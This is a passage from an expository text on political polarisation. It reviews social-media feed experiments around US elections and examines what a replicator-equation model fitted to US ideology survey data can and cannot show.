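If like-minded company hardens people's opinions, changing that company should change their opinions. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of those the algorithm selected. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but neither their views on political issues nor their feelings about the other party became measurably more or less polarised.

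Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) intervened more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Among about 23,000 users, they cut the content that some saw from like-minded sources by about a third, also for three months. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance, including ideological extremity and hostility to the other party.

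These results fit sorting without hardening, since users' feeds contained a lot of like-minded content but seeing less of it did not moderate their opinions. The results are weaker evidence against the replicator models than they seem. In the town with two districts, cutting like-minded content by a third would lower the homophily ratio h from 3 to 2, which is still enough to hold people at opposed extremes when b is 1. The factor x × (1 − x) makes a person at 0.95 respond about five times more slowly than a person at 0.5. So three months of this change on one platform might not shift opinions much even if the model were right, though people with moderate opinions should have moved more.

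Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the tone of the feed in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 volunteers on X installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and cooled by about 2 points in the second. The experiment shows that a feed can affect people within days, but it measured how people feel about their opponents, which none of the opinion models represents. Hostile posts could also work through either repulsion from one side or persuasion by the other.

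Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment with active American users in 2023. They randomly assigned people to the algorithm's feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Those who switched away from it did not move back, partly because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see. Neither switch significantly changed hostility to the other party. This looks more like a higher payoff for one side throughout the population than like two camps moving further apart. It also suggests that removing an algorithm may do little because the algorithm has already changed whom people follow.

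### A replicator equation fitted to surveys

Few researchers have fitted the replicator equation itself to data on opinions. Abeliuk, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the Evolution of Political Ideologies*, a conference poster, used the General Social Survey, which asks Americans to place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The researchers treated liberals, moderates and conservatives as three competing types and fitted the equation to their shares from 1974 to 2016. The payoff of being liberal, for example, is

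payoff of L = a_LL × x_L + a_LM × x_M + a_LC × x_C

where a_LM is what a liberal gains from meeting a moderate, and so on. Instead of deriving these payoffs from a theory, they estimated all nine from the data and used them to calculate where the shares would come to rest.

How much such a fit can show depends on how much freedom the payoffs allow. By the ratio law,

rate of change of ln(x_L / x_M) = (a_LL − a_ML) × x_L + (a_LM − a_MM) × x_M + (a_LC − a_MC) × x_C

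and the same holds for conservatives and moderates. Only differences between payoffs matter, which leaves six free numbers. They allow the two growth rates to be any linear functions of the shares. Over the four decades the shares moved only within a limited range, and within such a range almost any smooth process is nearly linear. Copying, ageing, migration between labels and slow changes in the news could all produce shares that the equation fits well.

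Suppose, in a simplified example with two types, that an opinion grows from 40% to 44% in forty years. A fixed payoff advantage of 0.0041 a year reproduces this, and so does an anti-coordination game with a balance point of one half. Halfway through, the share is 42.0% under the fixed advantage and 42.2% under the anti-coordination game. A survey of 1,500 people has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to tell them apart. But in the long run, the opinion takes over the whole population under the fixed advantage and stops at half under the anti-coordination game.

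Whenever the three shares return to the same values, the equation requires that they next change in the same direction, so no choice of payoffs could fit data that clearly broke this rule. If the fit is good, the estimated payoffs also summarise whether a label grew faster when it was common or when it was rare during those years. They cannot show that anybody compared payoffs, since Wang and Wu derived the same equation from a model in which people only keep and break links. Nor can they show that individuals changed their minds, because the survey mostly interviews new people each time, and young liberals replacing old conservatives would look the same as conservatives becoming liberals.

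A model fitted to part of the data would be more convincing if it predicted the remaining years, especially if it did so better than a forecast of no change. Researchers can also measure how individuals react and then test whether those reactions explain opinion across the population. Sabin-Miller and Harding (2025), in *Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics*, did this with recent survey data on individuals' psychology and sources of information. They simulated several rules for how ideology changes and found a plausible one that reproduced the present distribution of American opinion. Their approach limits the choice of rule using evidence separate from the distribution the rule has to explain.

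Abeliuk and colleagues also fitted a version with separate populations of Democrats, independents and Republicans, which bears more directly on polarisation. They plotted its path for 2,000 years, but 42 years of data cannot support a forecast that long, for the reason shown in the two-type example.

Another survey gives reason to doubt that the public is split. From 1972 to 2012, the American National Election Studies asked people to place themselves on a similar seven-point scale. According to *Why are U.S. Parties So Polarized?* (2020), the answers had a single peak at "moderate" in every survey year. If hardening had moved most people to the ends of the scale, there would have been two peaks. The paper therefore treats public opinion as one bell curve and looks to competition for voters to explain the gap between the parties.

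A fit with three types cannot detect people becoming more extreme within a type, because it groups slightly and extremely conservative people together. In Gallup's 2025 averages, reported by PsyPost, 35% of Americans called themselves conservative, 33% moderate and 28% liberal. These shares could come from a population divided into three camps of similar size, or from a single bell curve cut into three parts, with most of the conservatives and liberals only a step or two from the middle.
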